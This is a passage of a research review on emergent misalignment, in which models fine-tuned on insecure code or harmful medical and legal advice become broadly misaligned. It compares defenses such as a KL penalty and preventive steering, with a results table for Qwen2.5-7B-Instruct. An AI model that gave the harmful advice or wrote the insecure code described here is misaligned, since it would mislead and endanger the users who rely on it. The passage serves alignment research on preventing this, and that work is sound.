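The narrow model is better on 99% of the questions but has the higher loss. This example treats a whole answer as one choice, and the mechanism is only a guess, but it shows how a simple rule can have a lower loss than a more accurate one.

This learning preference depends on the starting model as well as the data. The medical examples contain nothing about other subjects, whichever solution the model finds. The general solution is easier to learn partly because the starting model seems to have acquired a broad notion of harmful behaviour before fine-tuning. In the artificial language of Askin and colleagues, changing the pre-training data changed how far the effects of later fine-tuning spread. When the share of pre-training examples with the second kind of answer rose from 32.5% to 100%, the spread to other domains roughly doubled on the hardest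 task, from about 7% to 15%, but hardly changed on the easiest.

The preference for the general solution isn't an optimizer artifact either, at least for harmful advice. A setting such as missing warmup can damage behaviour without helping the model learn its task, whereas the general solution helps it learn by lowering the loss. Any recipe that lowers the loss well is therefore likely to move the model towards that solution. This fits the results with 29 schedules and the finding that medical advice misaligned Qwen under both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

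Comparing datasets and recipes from one starting model can't reveal such a preference. Measuring it would require changing the starting model while holding the dataset and recipe fixed. Schreiber and Goldstein nearly did this with 12 open models, but they set the learning rate separately for each, so some of the variation may come from the recipe.

### Regularization on the same harmful data

Regularization means adding something to training that discourages unwanted changes. It can test whether broad misalignment is separable from the narrow task, because it leaves the harmful examples as they are. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* compares several kinds. One is a KL penalty, calculated on the harmful training examples themselves, so this version adds no new data:

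total loss = ordinary loss + 0.1 × KL

Another method is preventive steering, in which the researchers add a fixed vector associated with evil behaviour to the model's activations during training and remove it afterwards. The vector already pushes the model towards harmful answers, so the weights don't have to change as much to produce them. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where narrow misalignment is the share of misaligned answers within the training domain.

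| Data | Method | Broad misalignment | Narrow misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | None | 4.01% | 51.60% |
| Code | KL penalty | 0.38% | 25.69% |
| Code | Preventive steering | 0.08% | 51.28% |
| Medical advice | None | 19.75% | 51.73% |
| Medical advice | KL penalty | 1.58% | 35.77% |
| Medical advice | Preventive steering | 0.17% | 29.67% |
| Legal advice | None | 25.29% | 22.73% |
| Legal advice | KL penalty | 2.21% | 8.73% |
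| Legal advice | Preventive steering | 1.00% | 3.93% |

The KL penalty removed about nine-tenths of the broad misalignment in each case, but the models also learned less of the harmful task, which may explain part of the improvement. The same penalty also stopped the model from learning a harmless artificial task, arithmetic in which the usual symbols had swapped meanings.

When the training data was insecure code, preventive steering eliminated nearly all broad misalignment, while the model wrote insecure code as often as before. Drake and Eberstadt also removed most of the misalignment caused by insecure code without changing the data. With harmful medical and legal advice, neither method separated broad misalignment from the trained behaviour so cleanly. Misalignment from code seems to depend more on the training recipe than misalignment from harmful advice does, but both studies used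 Qwen2.5 models, so this may not hold for other models.

When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from a misalignment direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, broad misalignment rose from about 19% to 28%. Steering along matched random directions did not raise it. The weights may have moved further towards harmful behaviour to compensate for the steering.

A fairer test of the KL penalty would continue training until narrow misalignment matched that of the ordinary run, then compare rates of broad misalignment. The penalty might then look less effective. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes another method that penalises changes in selected internal features of the model. This method worked well for one pass through the data, but misalignment eventually returned when training continued with the constraint still in place.
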